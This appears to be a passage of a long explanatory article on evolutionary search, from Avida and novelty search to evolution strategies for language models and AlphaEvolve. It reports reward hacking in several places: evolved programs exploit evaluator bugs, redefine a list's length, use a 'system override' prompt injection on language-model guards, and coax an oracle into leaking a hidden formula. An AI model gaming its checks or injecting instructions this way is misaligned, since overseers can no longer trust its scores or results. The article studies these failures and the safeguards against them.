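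In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Avida, a system in which small self-copying programs compete for processor time. The hardest task, EQU, was to compare two strings of bits and output 1 wherever they matched. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the system also gave extra processor time for eight simpler logical operations, but in none of 50 when it rewarded EQU alone. *The artificial life lesson*, an article by a software company, concludes that evolution finds complex behaviour only when the environment rewards the steps along the way.

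The experimenters had to know that EQU can be built from simpler logical operations, though not the exact route, because no single one of those operations was essential. For many goals, nobody knows what the simpler parts are, and staged training has the same limitation.

A graded score eases the bootstrap problem. Stimpson evolved populations of 20 programs to sort lists of numbers, scoring a program higher if it left the numbers closer to their proper places. Stimpson also generated random programs to measure D, the share that could already sort. Evolution needed a number of generations roughly proportional to 1/√D, whereas random generation needs a number of programs proportional to 1/D. A search that rewards only success can do no better than random generation until a program succeeds.

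| Programming language for the task | Share of random programs that sort | Median generations, graded score | Generations of random programs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level, 2 variables | 1 in 760 | 242 | 26 |
| High-level, 20 variables | 1 in 474,000 | 10,580 | 16,000 |
| Low-level, 2 variables | 1 in 31 million | 34,934 | 1.1 million |

The last column is calculated from the measured shares. On the easiest version, evolution was about nine times slower than random guessing, but on the hardest it was about 30 times faster. A graded score therefore matters most on hard problems. Even so, if each new requirement makes working programs 100 times rarer, it multiplies the number of generations by ten, so ten new requirements multiply it by ten billion. Stimpson's relationship is approximate and comes from very small programs, so it may not hold at that scale.

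### When a better score leads away from the goal

A graded score can also be deceptive, meaning that improvements in fitness lead away from the intended goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when people try to pull their fingers out and loosens only when they push them further in. They argue that ambitious goals are especially likely to be deceptive, because the steps that lead to them often don't resemble them.

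They tested this with a simulated robot in two mazes. Six sensors measured the robot's distance to the walls, and four showed the direction of the goal. The search began with very small neural networks and gradually added connections. Fitness was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and in the harder one the robot had to move far away from the goal before it could reach it.

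Lehman and Stanley compared this fitness function with novelty search, which rewards a robot for finishing in a place where few others have finished. The novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier, highly novel ones. In the maze, dist was the square of the distance between two final positions.

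Suppose the goal is at (0, 10), there is a dead end at (0, 8), and three robots have already finished at (0, 8), (0, 7) and (1, 8). Another robot that finishes at (0, 8) is only 2 units from the goal, but its novelty, measured as the mean squared distance to the three earlier endpoints, is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A robot that finishes at (6, 0) is almost 12 units from the goal, but its novelty is (100 + 85 + 89) / 3 = 91. Selection for fitness, measured as closeness to the goal, therefore keeps the robot in the dead end, while selection for novelty keeps the robot at (6, 0).

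The team ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

| What selection favoured | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 instead of 3 for closeness to the goal.) On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 robots and the fitness function needed 56,334. On the hard maze, the fitness function did no better than random selection. Both scores used only the robot's final position, so extra information about the route doesn't explain novelty search's advantage. In a second experiment, with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search also produced better walkers than a fitness function did.

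### Where novelty search gets lost

The maze experiments partly support the common objection that novelty search works only where there are few ways to behave. But when Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during a run instead of once at the end, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour, novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss of speed. They suggest this is because the networks start small, so simple behaviours appear before the endless variety of chaotic ones.

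But novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs when two of the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot could now reach new places by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about walls. Using the fitness function instead didn't help, as it succeeded in only 2 of 100 runs. Novelty search therefore seems to cope with a long description of behaviour, but not with an environment where novelty is easy to find.

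Somebody also has to choose what counts as different behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze could be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as alike and lost useful discoveries. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure, like a fitness function, must suit the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls choosing the measure the hardest part of the method, reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and adds a person to guide the search.

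Novelty search doesn't always solve enclosed mazes either. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24, even after the experimenters had tuned the number of neighbours for each maze. It also doesn't prevent exploits, because a simulator bug that throws a robot into a strange position would earn a high novelty score.

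### How much can a score teach?

There are 100! ways to rank 100 candidates, so a ranking carries at most log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits of information, or about five bits per candidate. A search that keeps the best half and ignores their order uses at most 96 bits, and one that keeps only the winner uses fewer than 7. If each test shows only success or failure, and one candidate in 1,000 succeeds, 100 results together carry only about 1.1 bits on average. The bootstrap problem is the extreme case, in which all candidates score the same and their scores give selection no information.

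A gradient contains one number for each parameter, or adjustable value, in a neural network. For a network with seven billion parameters, calculating all seven billion numbers takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. The numbers aren't all independent or equally useful, but together they give a direction in which to change the whole network.

Evolution is at less of a disadvantage when the reward comes from a game or from a program that checks answers. No formula connects the network's parameters to such a reward, so reinforcement learning also has to rely on a score for each attempt. It can calculate how to make the actions it took more likely, but it needs the score to tell whether they were worth repeating. If information is the main obstacle, evolution should fall far behind gradient descent on tasks where every example comes with the right answer, but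 compare much better with reinforcement learning.

### Evolution strategies on Atari

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compared an evolution strategy with reinforcement learning on 51 Atari games. As in the later Q*bert experiments, the strategy played a game with each of many randomly altered copies of a network, then moved the original network towards the alterations that had scored well. It used only the ranking of the scores, so each step could get at most log₂(n!) bits of information from n candidates.

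It beat A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. It used about three times as much game play (one billion frames against 320 million) but a similar amount of computation, because it did not calculate gradients. On simulated robots, it needed up to about eight times as much experience as another reinforcement learning method for the harder tasks, but often less for the easier ones.

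Computers can also easily share the work of an evolution strategy, because if they all generate the same random alterations, they only need to send each other one score per candidate. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

Salimans and colleagues give two reasons why an evolution strategy can still work on a large network. First, reinforcement learning tries out random actions, so the noise in its estimates grows with the number of actions taken in a game. An evolution strategy avoids this because it alters the network once and then plays the whole game with it. Second, more parameters don't always make a task harder. Giving a simple model two copies of every input, for example, doubles its parameters without making the problem more difficult.

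The bootstrap problem still appeared. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of moves to earn any points, the evolution strategy scored 0 and A3C averaged 53. In some other games, the randomly altered networks pressed the same button whatever was on the screen. The team solved this by making the networks more sensitive to small changes in the picture. This change left the reward as it was, but it meant that the search still depended on human design.

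### Thirty candidates and billions of parameters

The Atari networks had at most a few million parameters, while large language models have billions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to every parameter of seven language models that other companies had already trained. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and each generation had only 30 candidates.

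Qiu and colleagues' evolutionary method raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 to 21 for two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning reached no more than 0.5%. A ranking of 30 candidates carries at most 108 bits of information. Qiu and colleagues used the scores themselves, which can carry somewhat more, but still very little for a model with billions of parameters.

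Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, from the same laboratory, investigated how this is possible. They trained a model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. Partway through training, all 30 altered copies regularly did worse than the model they came from, yet the model continued to improve. The rule for each step explains why:

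step = α × Cov(score, alteration) / σ_R,

where α sets the size of the step and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 30 scores. As in Price's equation, what matters is the covariance between a trait and the score, here among the altered copies. If the original scores 80 and the copies score between 60 and 70, the copies that score 70 still indicate a better direction than those that score 60. The original then takes a much smaller step in that direction, too small to do the damage that the full alterations did.

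Most of the step is still random. For each unit that the model moves in the useful direction, it moves about √(7 billion / 30) ≈ 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Dailey and colleagues approximate the average improvement per step as

α × σ × |g|² / σ_R − α² × tr(Q) / (2N),

where σ is the size of the alterations, g is the gradient, N is the number of candidates, and tr(Q) measures how sharply the score falls away in all directions combined. N appears only in the second term, the cost of moving at random. Once that cost is small, more candidates hardly help, and in the Sudoku experiment the benefit levelled off at about 30.

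These models can evidently absorb a lot of random change without harm, so the number of bits per parameter is a poor guide to whether a search will work. *Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry, in which almost all of a small population's step is irrelevant, and concludes that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable in language models. The Countdown and Sudoku results contradict that as a general claim, though they come from narrow tasks.

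Other groups have found more mixed results. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO, mainly on mathematics problems and with similar amounts of computation. GRPO improved more when a model had one attempt at each question, but evolution strategies did better when it had 16 or 32. In 15 of the 18 comparisons in one set, GRPO left the model worse than before at both 16 and 32 attempts. Ba and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller populations, the opposite of what a simple count of bits per parameter would suggest.

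*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models lose other abilities when trained with evolution strategies. Ba and colleagues found that models mostly kept these abilities under suitable settings, and they attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on small training sets.

The type of score still matters. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts earlier work that needed only one pair of candidates per step, because it scored the probability of each correct word, with work that marked whole answers right or wrong and seemed to need about 30. Below a certain population size, almost no pair of candidates differs in a useful way and training stalls. The usual way of standardising scores adds to the problem because it turns any two different scores into +1 and −1, so a tiny difference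 between two candidates has the same effect as a huge one.

All these language models had already learned from enormous amounts of text by gradient descent. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) evolved a small language model from scratch to predict text, a task where every character supplies a right answer. They made each alteration from two thin matrices instead of one large one, so a single graphics processor could test populations of up to 1,048,576. With the largest population, the model predicted text slightly better than a network trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But it took about 180 times as much processor time, and a population of two did far worse. The two networks also had different designs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the training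 method.

This fits the prediction. Evolution can compete with reinforcement learning when both depend on a score for each attempt, but it takes a lot of compute on tasks where gradient-based training could learn from the right answer for every character.

### Do evolution strategies avoid reward hacking?

Qiu and colleagues also report that their method was less prone to exploits. They trained a model to give short answers, and the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For the request "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer is "Red", but any three characters would earn the full reward.

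GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, until the team added a large enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy got similar rewards without producing nonsense, even though it had no such penalty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly altered copies of a model. Suppose an exploit scores 1, but half of the altered copies lose it and score 0. The exploit then averages 0.5, so a legitimate solution whose copies all score 0.8 does better.

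This averaging protects only against fragile exploits. If small alterations ruin the intended solution more often than the exploit, it favours the exploit. The two Q*bert tricks came from an evolution strategy. The result for short answers comes from one task with four runs per setting, so it doesn't show that evolution strategies are safer in general.

### What evolved in Tierra

Worlds without a fitness function avoid the bootstrap problem by starting with an organism that can already copy itself. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray released an 80-instruction program of this kind into Tierra, a simulated computer with about 30 kinds of instruction. Tierra gave each program a share of processor time, made random changes to the code, and deleted programs when memory filled up. According to *The artificial life lesson*, Ray had expected to spend years adjusting the system, but a complex ecology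 appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

Some programs lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. In Ray's published account, an early parasite was 45 instructions long. (*The artificial life lesson* instead gives that length for shortened versions of the ancestor.) With equal shares of processor time, a 45-instruction program can copy itself almost twice as fast as an 80-instruction one if a host is nearby. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Later, some programs evolved to reproduce only in groups, and others evolved to cheat the groups.

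The parasites that evolved in Tierra were unplanned, but they weren't exploits, because Ray had set no task for them to evade. His rules still determined which programs spread. Programs needed only processor time and memory, and all they had to do was copy themselves, so short code had a lasting advantage. Some self-copying programs shrank to 22 instructions. Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar systems all eventually struggled to produce anything new.

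### The species that ate its young

In Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld, described in 1994, organisms had bodies, simulated vision and neural networks that could learn. They moved around a flat world where they could eat, fight and mate, and their only goal was to survive. Lehman and Stanley report that flocking and foraging emerged without anyone specifying them, but that innovation eventually seemed to slow in PolyWorld too.

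According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, organisms in one version of the PolyWorld simulation used energy to stay alive but not to give birth. One species hardly moved. Its members mated, then ate their children or mated with them to produce more children to eat. If a child starts life with 50 units of energy that its parents didn't supply, the parents can gain energy by eating it. Taking those 50 units from the parents at birth removes that gain.

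This resembles the free energy that Sims's swimming creatures got from arithmetic errors, although PolyWorld had no score to maximise. Even without a fitness function, whoever writes the rules for energy, birth and death still decides what selection will favour, and can make the same kind of mistake.

### Why do such worlds run out of novelty?

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms without a fixed target, though researchers don't agree on an exact definition. Existing tests for it may be too easy to pass. A simulated world called Geb passed one statistical test, but Lehman and Stanley note that it didn't approach the diversity or complexity of nature.

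A common explanation is that the worlds are too simple and need more realistic detail. Tierra partly supports this. Its programs kept changing while hosts and parasites created new problems for each other, but the world had little else for them to use. The maze without outer walls suggests that size alone isn't enough, because the extra space gave robots more places to go but nothing to learn there. A richer world has to offer new problems that its current inhabitants can almost solve.

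Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced POET in 2019 to generate such problems automatically. It pairs obstacle courses with simulated two-legged walkers and makes altered copies of the courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It keeps the copies that are neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, preferring courses unlike earlier ones. An evolution strategy trains each walker on its own course, and POET regularly checks whether a walker from one course does better on another than that course's own walker.

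In POET, one walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on one knee, and training on flat ground alone had left it stuck with that gait. Its copy had to stand up to cross a course with small stumps. When the standing version moved back to flat ground, it beat the kneeling one. POET also produced walkers for courses that the same evolution strategy couldn't solve from scratch.

The original POET eventually stopped producing new courses that it could solve. A 2020 version could generate a far greater variety of terrain, and its count of new, solved courses was still rising when the experiment ended. This is some of the best evidence that a limited world can hold evolution back, though the new version also measured novelty differently. Both versions used hand-designed rewards, which gave the walkers points for moving forwards and took points away for falling. People had also chosen the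 kind of problem, which was walking across obstacle courses.

### Letting a model judge what is interesting

A system that generates its own problems can produce endless trivial variations, such as a thousand obstacle courses with slightly different stumps. Some researchers now use a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to judge which results are interesting. In OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model writes the code for new simulated tasks. It compares each new task with similar earlier ones and rejects new ones that don't seem interestingly different. A reinforcement learning program trains on the remaining tasks.

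In work also published in 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues searched for artificial worlds using a model that links images with text. They looked for simple rules that kept producing pictures the model measured as new. The results included grids of cells that, like John Conway's Game of Life, continued to produce new patterns.

This approach could help with the weakness of novelty search, because the experimenter no longer has to write a separate measure of behaviour for every world. But the model learned to measure differences by training on text and pictures that people made, so human judgement enters through the training data. The model is also a learned fitness function, so there is the same risk that a search will exploit its mistakes.

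### The argument from natural evolution

Natural evolution seems to prove that all of these obstacles can be overcome. It had no designed reward, no measure of novelty and no gradient. Its low rate of information needn't prevent success either. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, or 6.4 billion bits at two bits per letter. Ranking 100 candidates supplies at most 525 bits per generation, and at that rate a search would need about 12 million generations to specify as many bits as the genome holds. That is slow, but life has existed for more than three billion years.

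One answer is that no experiment comes close to the scale of natural evolution. William Whitman and colleagues estimated in 1998 that about 1.7 × 10³⁰ new cells of bacteria and similar microbes form every year. Even with a population of a million, the size that Sarkar and colleagues used, a computer would need more than 10²⁴ generations to test as many candidates as nature produces in a year. Most of those microbes contributed nothing to the evolution of brains, so a more direct search would need fewer candidates, but nobody knows how many fewer.

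In nature, the environment also provided much of the guidance that a designer supplies in an experiment. Organisms faced predators, parasites, changing climates and one another, and small improvements in sight or movement often helped them survive. Reproductive success was graded from the beginning, since an organism can leave one, two or a hundred offspring. Natural evolution therefore shows what is possible without a designed reward, but it doesn't show that a signal recording only success or failure is enough.

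Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth is weak evidence that the process is reliable, because people can only find themselves on a planet where it succeeded, however rare such planets are. Intelligent behaviour in distantly related animals, such as crows and octopuses, is better evidence, but only about the evolutionary steps after their lineages split from the human one.

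Biologists also disagree about why life became more complex. Lehman and Stanley describe a controversial view that selection wasn't the main cause. On this view, life began near the minimum possible complexity, so random change had more room to increase it than to reduce it. Strong selection can also prevent innovation, according to this view. If that is right, copying nature's struggle for survival more faithfully may not be the best way to get complex results. Lehman and Stanley therefore chose to reward novelty directly.

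### Which explanation fits which task?

When evolution starts from scratch on a single difficult goal, poor guidance best explains its failures. In Avida, rewarding simpler operations raised the success rate from zero to almost half. In the hard maze, replacing a deceptive score raised the number of successful runs from 3 to 39 out of 40. The candidates, world and population size could stay the same in the maze, so neither a lack of computing power nor a poor world can explain the difference.

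The small amount of information evolution gets to learn from best explains why it hasn't replaced gradient descent for training large networks from scratch on data with known answers. It explains much less about training an existing language model with a score for each answer, where 30 candidates can be enough for evolution to work.

Tierra and PolyWorld most likely slowed down because their worlds were not rich enough, since their organisms had no fixed goal and could already reproduce. This conclusion is less certain. POET provides some experimental support, but nobody has yet built a world rich enough to show that invention would continue indefinitely.

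Other limits can make any of these problems worse. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) emphasises the amount of computing required, the difficulty of choosing settings, and how a genome represents a solution. Representation can determine whether a search gets started at all, as it did for the Atari networks that kept pressing one button. AlphaEvolve addresses this problem by using a language model to propose changes to programs, but it keeps an explicit score.

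## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, still copies, varies and scores programs, but a large language model writes the variations. The model was trained on human code and text, so its edits make sense far more often than random ones. It can also write tricks that random edits would almost never produce, including some that fool the scoring code.

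### How AlphaEvolve works

According to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple program to start from, and an evaluation function that scores each new program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses some of the better programs from its archive and puts them into a prompt, with the problem description and any advice from the user.
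2. The language model writes a changed version of the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it.
4. Programs that score well join the archive and can become parents.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to keep the archive varied. One divides the programs into separate populations called islands. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps good programs of each type, much as the six-legged robot's designers kept the fastest gait for each pattern of foot contact.

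*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives a small example in which a program proposes the centres of some circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius and returns it as the score. Suppose four equal circles must fit into a square with sides of length 1. Placing each centre 0.25 from the two nearest sides allows a radius of 0.25. If the evaluator checked whether the circles overlapped but not whether they stayed inside the square, a program could score much higher by placing the centres far apart.

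The table compares this loop with ordinary genetic programming.

| Step | Random mutation | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually random programs | A simple program and a description of the problem |
| What shapes a change | The parents' code and chance | The parents' code, the description, the user's advice and the model's training |
| Typical change | Swapping, deleting or altering a piece of code | Rewriting a passage or a whole program |
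| Cost of a change | Almost nothing | At least one call to a language model |
| Deciding what to keep | The score, sometimes with a rule for variety | The same |

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of samples from a language model are enough for AlphaEvolve, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. AlphaEvolve can also evolve hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch.

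Because each call to the language model is expensive, Georgiev and colleagues usually evolved programs that search for an answer instead of stating one. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. One call could therefore produce a program that ran millions of trials without calling the model again.

This also makes the search more likely to find errors in the evaluator. If 1,000 programs each try a million answers, the evaluator scores a billion. A scoring error that affects one answer in 100 million would turn up about ten times, and the programs are built to keep whatever scores best.

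### What the model's knowledge adds

The language model has its effect in the second term of Price's equation, the one for differences between parents and offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × δ) / w̄,

where δ is the average change in a trait from a program to its offspring, and E is the average over the population. Suppose no program yet uses a certain trick, so the covariance is zero, and all the programs have the same score. If random edits produce the trick in one child in a million, its share rises by 0.0001 percentage points in a generation. If a language model writes it into one child in 50, its share rises by 2 points, and selection can then spread it. The calculation is the same whether the trick is a better algorithm or an exploit.

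Some mathematical results show the benefit clearly. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to find the function that gives the largest possible value in the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a result about waves and frequencies. It proposed the correct answer, a bell curve, either immediately or after one or two rounds. An ordinary numerical search would have produced a long list of numbers that resembled the curve, but not its formula.

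AlphaEvolve did less well on the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, where bell curves and other natural guesses are wrong. The language models didn't seem to connect the scoring formula with published work on the problem. The search reached 1.508, and a hint based on an earlier paper raised the result to about 1.533. The best possible value is about 1.568.

A stronger model helps in some ways but not others. On one fairly easy problem, runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as runs with an expensive one, but cost less overall. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheaper models' ideas, though usually worse, added variety.

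Many of the edits these systems make are less inventive than a new algorithm. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four similar systems, using five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. Another language model sorted the edits into nine types, and the most common was adjusting numbers in the code, such as step sizes and limits.

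Structural changes were rarer but more likely to raise a program's score. Edits that changed a program's overall design had 1.55 times the odds of raising it. The ratio was 3.58 for edits that brought in an outside code library, but that figure is less certain because it is based on 104 edits, and this was the only type of edit on which the model and human checkers agreed poorly.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard optimisation method with 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of the programs. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run. On the mathematical tasks, conventional tuning could therefore often have replaced the later part of the run.

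In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. Evidently, a model that knows how to program can still repeat a failed change when the prompt leaves out what has already failed.

### Exploited mathematical verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It also produced what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which programs scored well through loopholes in the evaluator.

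This happened on the first problem they tried. AlphaEvolve proposed functions, and the evaluator scored each one by estimating several areas under curves. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, but AlphaEvolve always eventually proposed a highly irregular function for which the estimates were wrong, giving it a score far above that limit.

For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by measuring its height at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The curve sin²(10πx) is zero at all of these points, so the evaluator estimates an area of zero, although the true area is 0.5. The score in this problem divides by the square of an area, so a tiny estimate of that area can make the score enormous.

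The team says it would now allow only step functions, which are constant across intervals of fixed width. The area under a step function is exactly the sum of each step's height times its width, so the calculation misses nothing between the measured points. This approach worked well on related problems, but the team doesn't report returning to the original one.

Another exploit came from a geometric mistake in the scoring. The task was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for every possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, with density of connections on the horizontal axis and share of triangles on the vertical axis. The evaluator then joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them.

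The team noticed the problem when the area became smaller than the known optimum. The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between two valid points can pass through values that no network can achieve. For example, the smallest shares of triangles at densities of 1/2 and 2/3 are 0 and 2/9. Halfway between these densities, the straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible.

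The new rule joined the points so that the estimate could never fall below the true curve. From each point, the evaluator drew a level line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and counted the area under all these lines. With only the two points above, the rule gives 0.222 at the halfway density. This is too high, but an overestimate can't produce an impossible score. More points bring the estimate closer to the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct curve.

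Rounding errors also caused trouble. Computers usually store fractions as approximations, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives a number slightly above 0.3. Some problems depended on the last place where a function changes from negative to positive, and a tiny rounding error can hide such a change. The team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, the team needed exact fractions and extra digits.

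The team built other safeguards into the scoring from the start.

| Task | Possible loophole | Rule that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Make seven equal cylinders all touch one another | Nearly parallel cylinders that meet very far away, where rounding errors matter more | They must touch inside a cube with sides of 100 |
| Place points so that no group of them forms a certain convex shape | Points that almost coincide or almost form a straight line | Reject the whole arrangement |
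| Make lines pass through as many points as possible | Near misses that rounding turns into hits | Use whole-number coordinates for points, and fractions for the lines' slopes and positions |

The last rule has a cost, because some arrangements of points and lines can't exist on a whole-number grid.

Exact scoring doesn't help if the tests cover too few cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one empty square in each row and column. The team using AlphaEvolve asked it for a program that worked for every n but scored the program only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for all the perfect squares, but when the team tested one of them on other sizes, its results were inconsistent. Such a program still does well on the contest's question,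 which used a 2,025 × 2,025 grid, because 2,025 is a perfect square (45²), but it is a poor solution to the general problem.

A surprising score can also mean that the experimenter is wrong. In a problem about polynomials, the mathematicians thought they knew the exact region of valid values and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by ruling out everything else. AlphaEvolve could not rule out part of the supposedly invalid region, because the mathematicians had overlooked the consequences of one of their own conditions. They then proposed two new inequalities, which another researcher later proved.

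### When the test contains another language model

Language models can also be part of the test setup, and they are much harder to make exact than arithmetic. Georgiev and colleagues built a game in which evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct answer, lost 1 unit each time it saw the function's value at a point, and lost 10 each time it asked a second language model a simple question. This "oracle" had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it.

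Testing one program took hundreds of calls, so the team could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. Some programs found questions that led the oracle to repeat the hidden formula in its answer, and the best ones competed on how quickly they could get it. The team then counted any answer other than "yes" or "no" as "yes". This kept the formula from reaching the programs, but the oracle still gave wrong answers to hard questions.

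In another experiment, a program had to find the best of three prizes by asking two questions of guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It used questions of the form "If I asked you whether the prize is behind door A, would you say yes?", which make a liar lie about a lie and so give the true answer. But the strategy averaged only $83, because the models playing the guards often got the logic wrong.

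Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried telling the guards to ignore their roles. In the last of these questions, it claimed that a system override required them to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. Unlike the original strategy, the override would fail if ordinary code played the guards and followed the rules perfectly, so it is an exploit if the goal was to solve the logic puzzle.

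In its written output, the language model had proposed attacking the framework of the simulation instead of playing within the rules, and had used the standard term for such an attack, "prompt injection". Unlike random mutations, a language model's edits can follow a written plan, whether or not the model has intentions. An experimenter can search the model's text for warnings, but some exploits may come without one.

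### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues studied how people outside Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve. They gave 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe access for three months. After a 45-minute introduction, each chose their own research problems. The team recorded every experiment, read the discussions in a shared chat channel and interviewed participants after three or four weeks. Two researchers independently looked for recurring themes.

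The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each, and published several papers based on the results. Many experiments were new versions of earlier ones. One participant started with short runs, changed the setup repeatedly and only then let a run continue for days.

Bäuerle and colleagues report that reward hacks were a "frequent failure pattern", but they don't say what share of the experiments was affected. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

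Another participant reported that AlphaEvolve had written its own list type and redefined the list's length. The study doesn't include the code, but the trick is easy to reproduce in Python, the language AlphaEvolve was using. Suppose the score is the number of points in a list, and the evaluator checks each point in turn. A program can define a list type that always reports a length of a million, then put three valid points in such a list. All three points pass the check, and the program scores a million.

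AlphaEvolve doesn't allow the program to change the evaluation function, but the program has changed what the function measures. A safer evaluator would copy the points one by one into an ordinary list and count them itself.

Random edits would almost never find this trick. Its code is about 50 characters long, and 50 characters chosen at random from the 95 on a standard keyboard would match it about once in 10⁹⁹ attempts. Genetic programming does better because it combines whole instructions, but it can use only those its designer supplied. GenProg, the program-repair tool, could copy such a list only if one already existed elsewhere in the program it was repairing. A language model can write one in a single edit, because defining new types is a normal part of Python programming.

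### What the critique agent caught and missed

Before an experiment started, a language model called a "critique agent" examined its setup. The agent's instructions listed loopholes that AlphaEvolve's developers had already encountered. Participants could also test the starting program and the evaluation function on a small scale.

Bäuerle and colleagues report that the agent was good at finding common loopholes and that users found it helpful, but reward hacks still often appeared once evolution began. They don't say how many loopholes the agent caught or missed, or whether it had checked the experiment with the redefined list. They acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well tools like this work.

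The agent was at a disadvantage because it read the setup before the search had written any programs. A long run can produce tens of thousands of them. Suppose a setup has ten loopholes, and each new program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting any particular one. If the agent closes nine, there is still an 86% chance that at least one program in a run of 20,000 will exploit the tenth. Also checking the highest-scoring programs during the run would catch some of the exploits the agent missed, because an exploit usually has to reach the top of the list to do much harm.

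### Faster code and agents that edit themselves

Exploits have also affected published claims. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. The company reported that some common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. People outside the company tested the code and found that some of the results were wrong.

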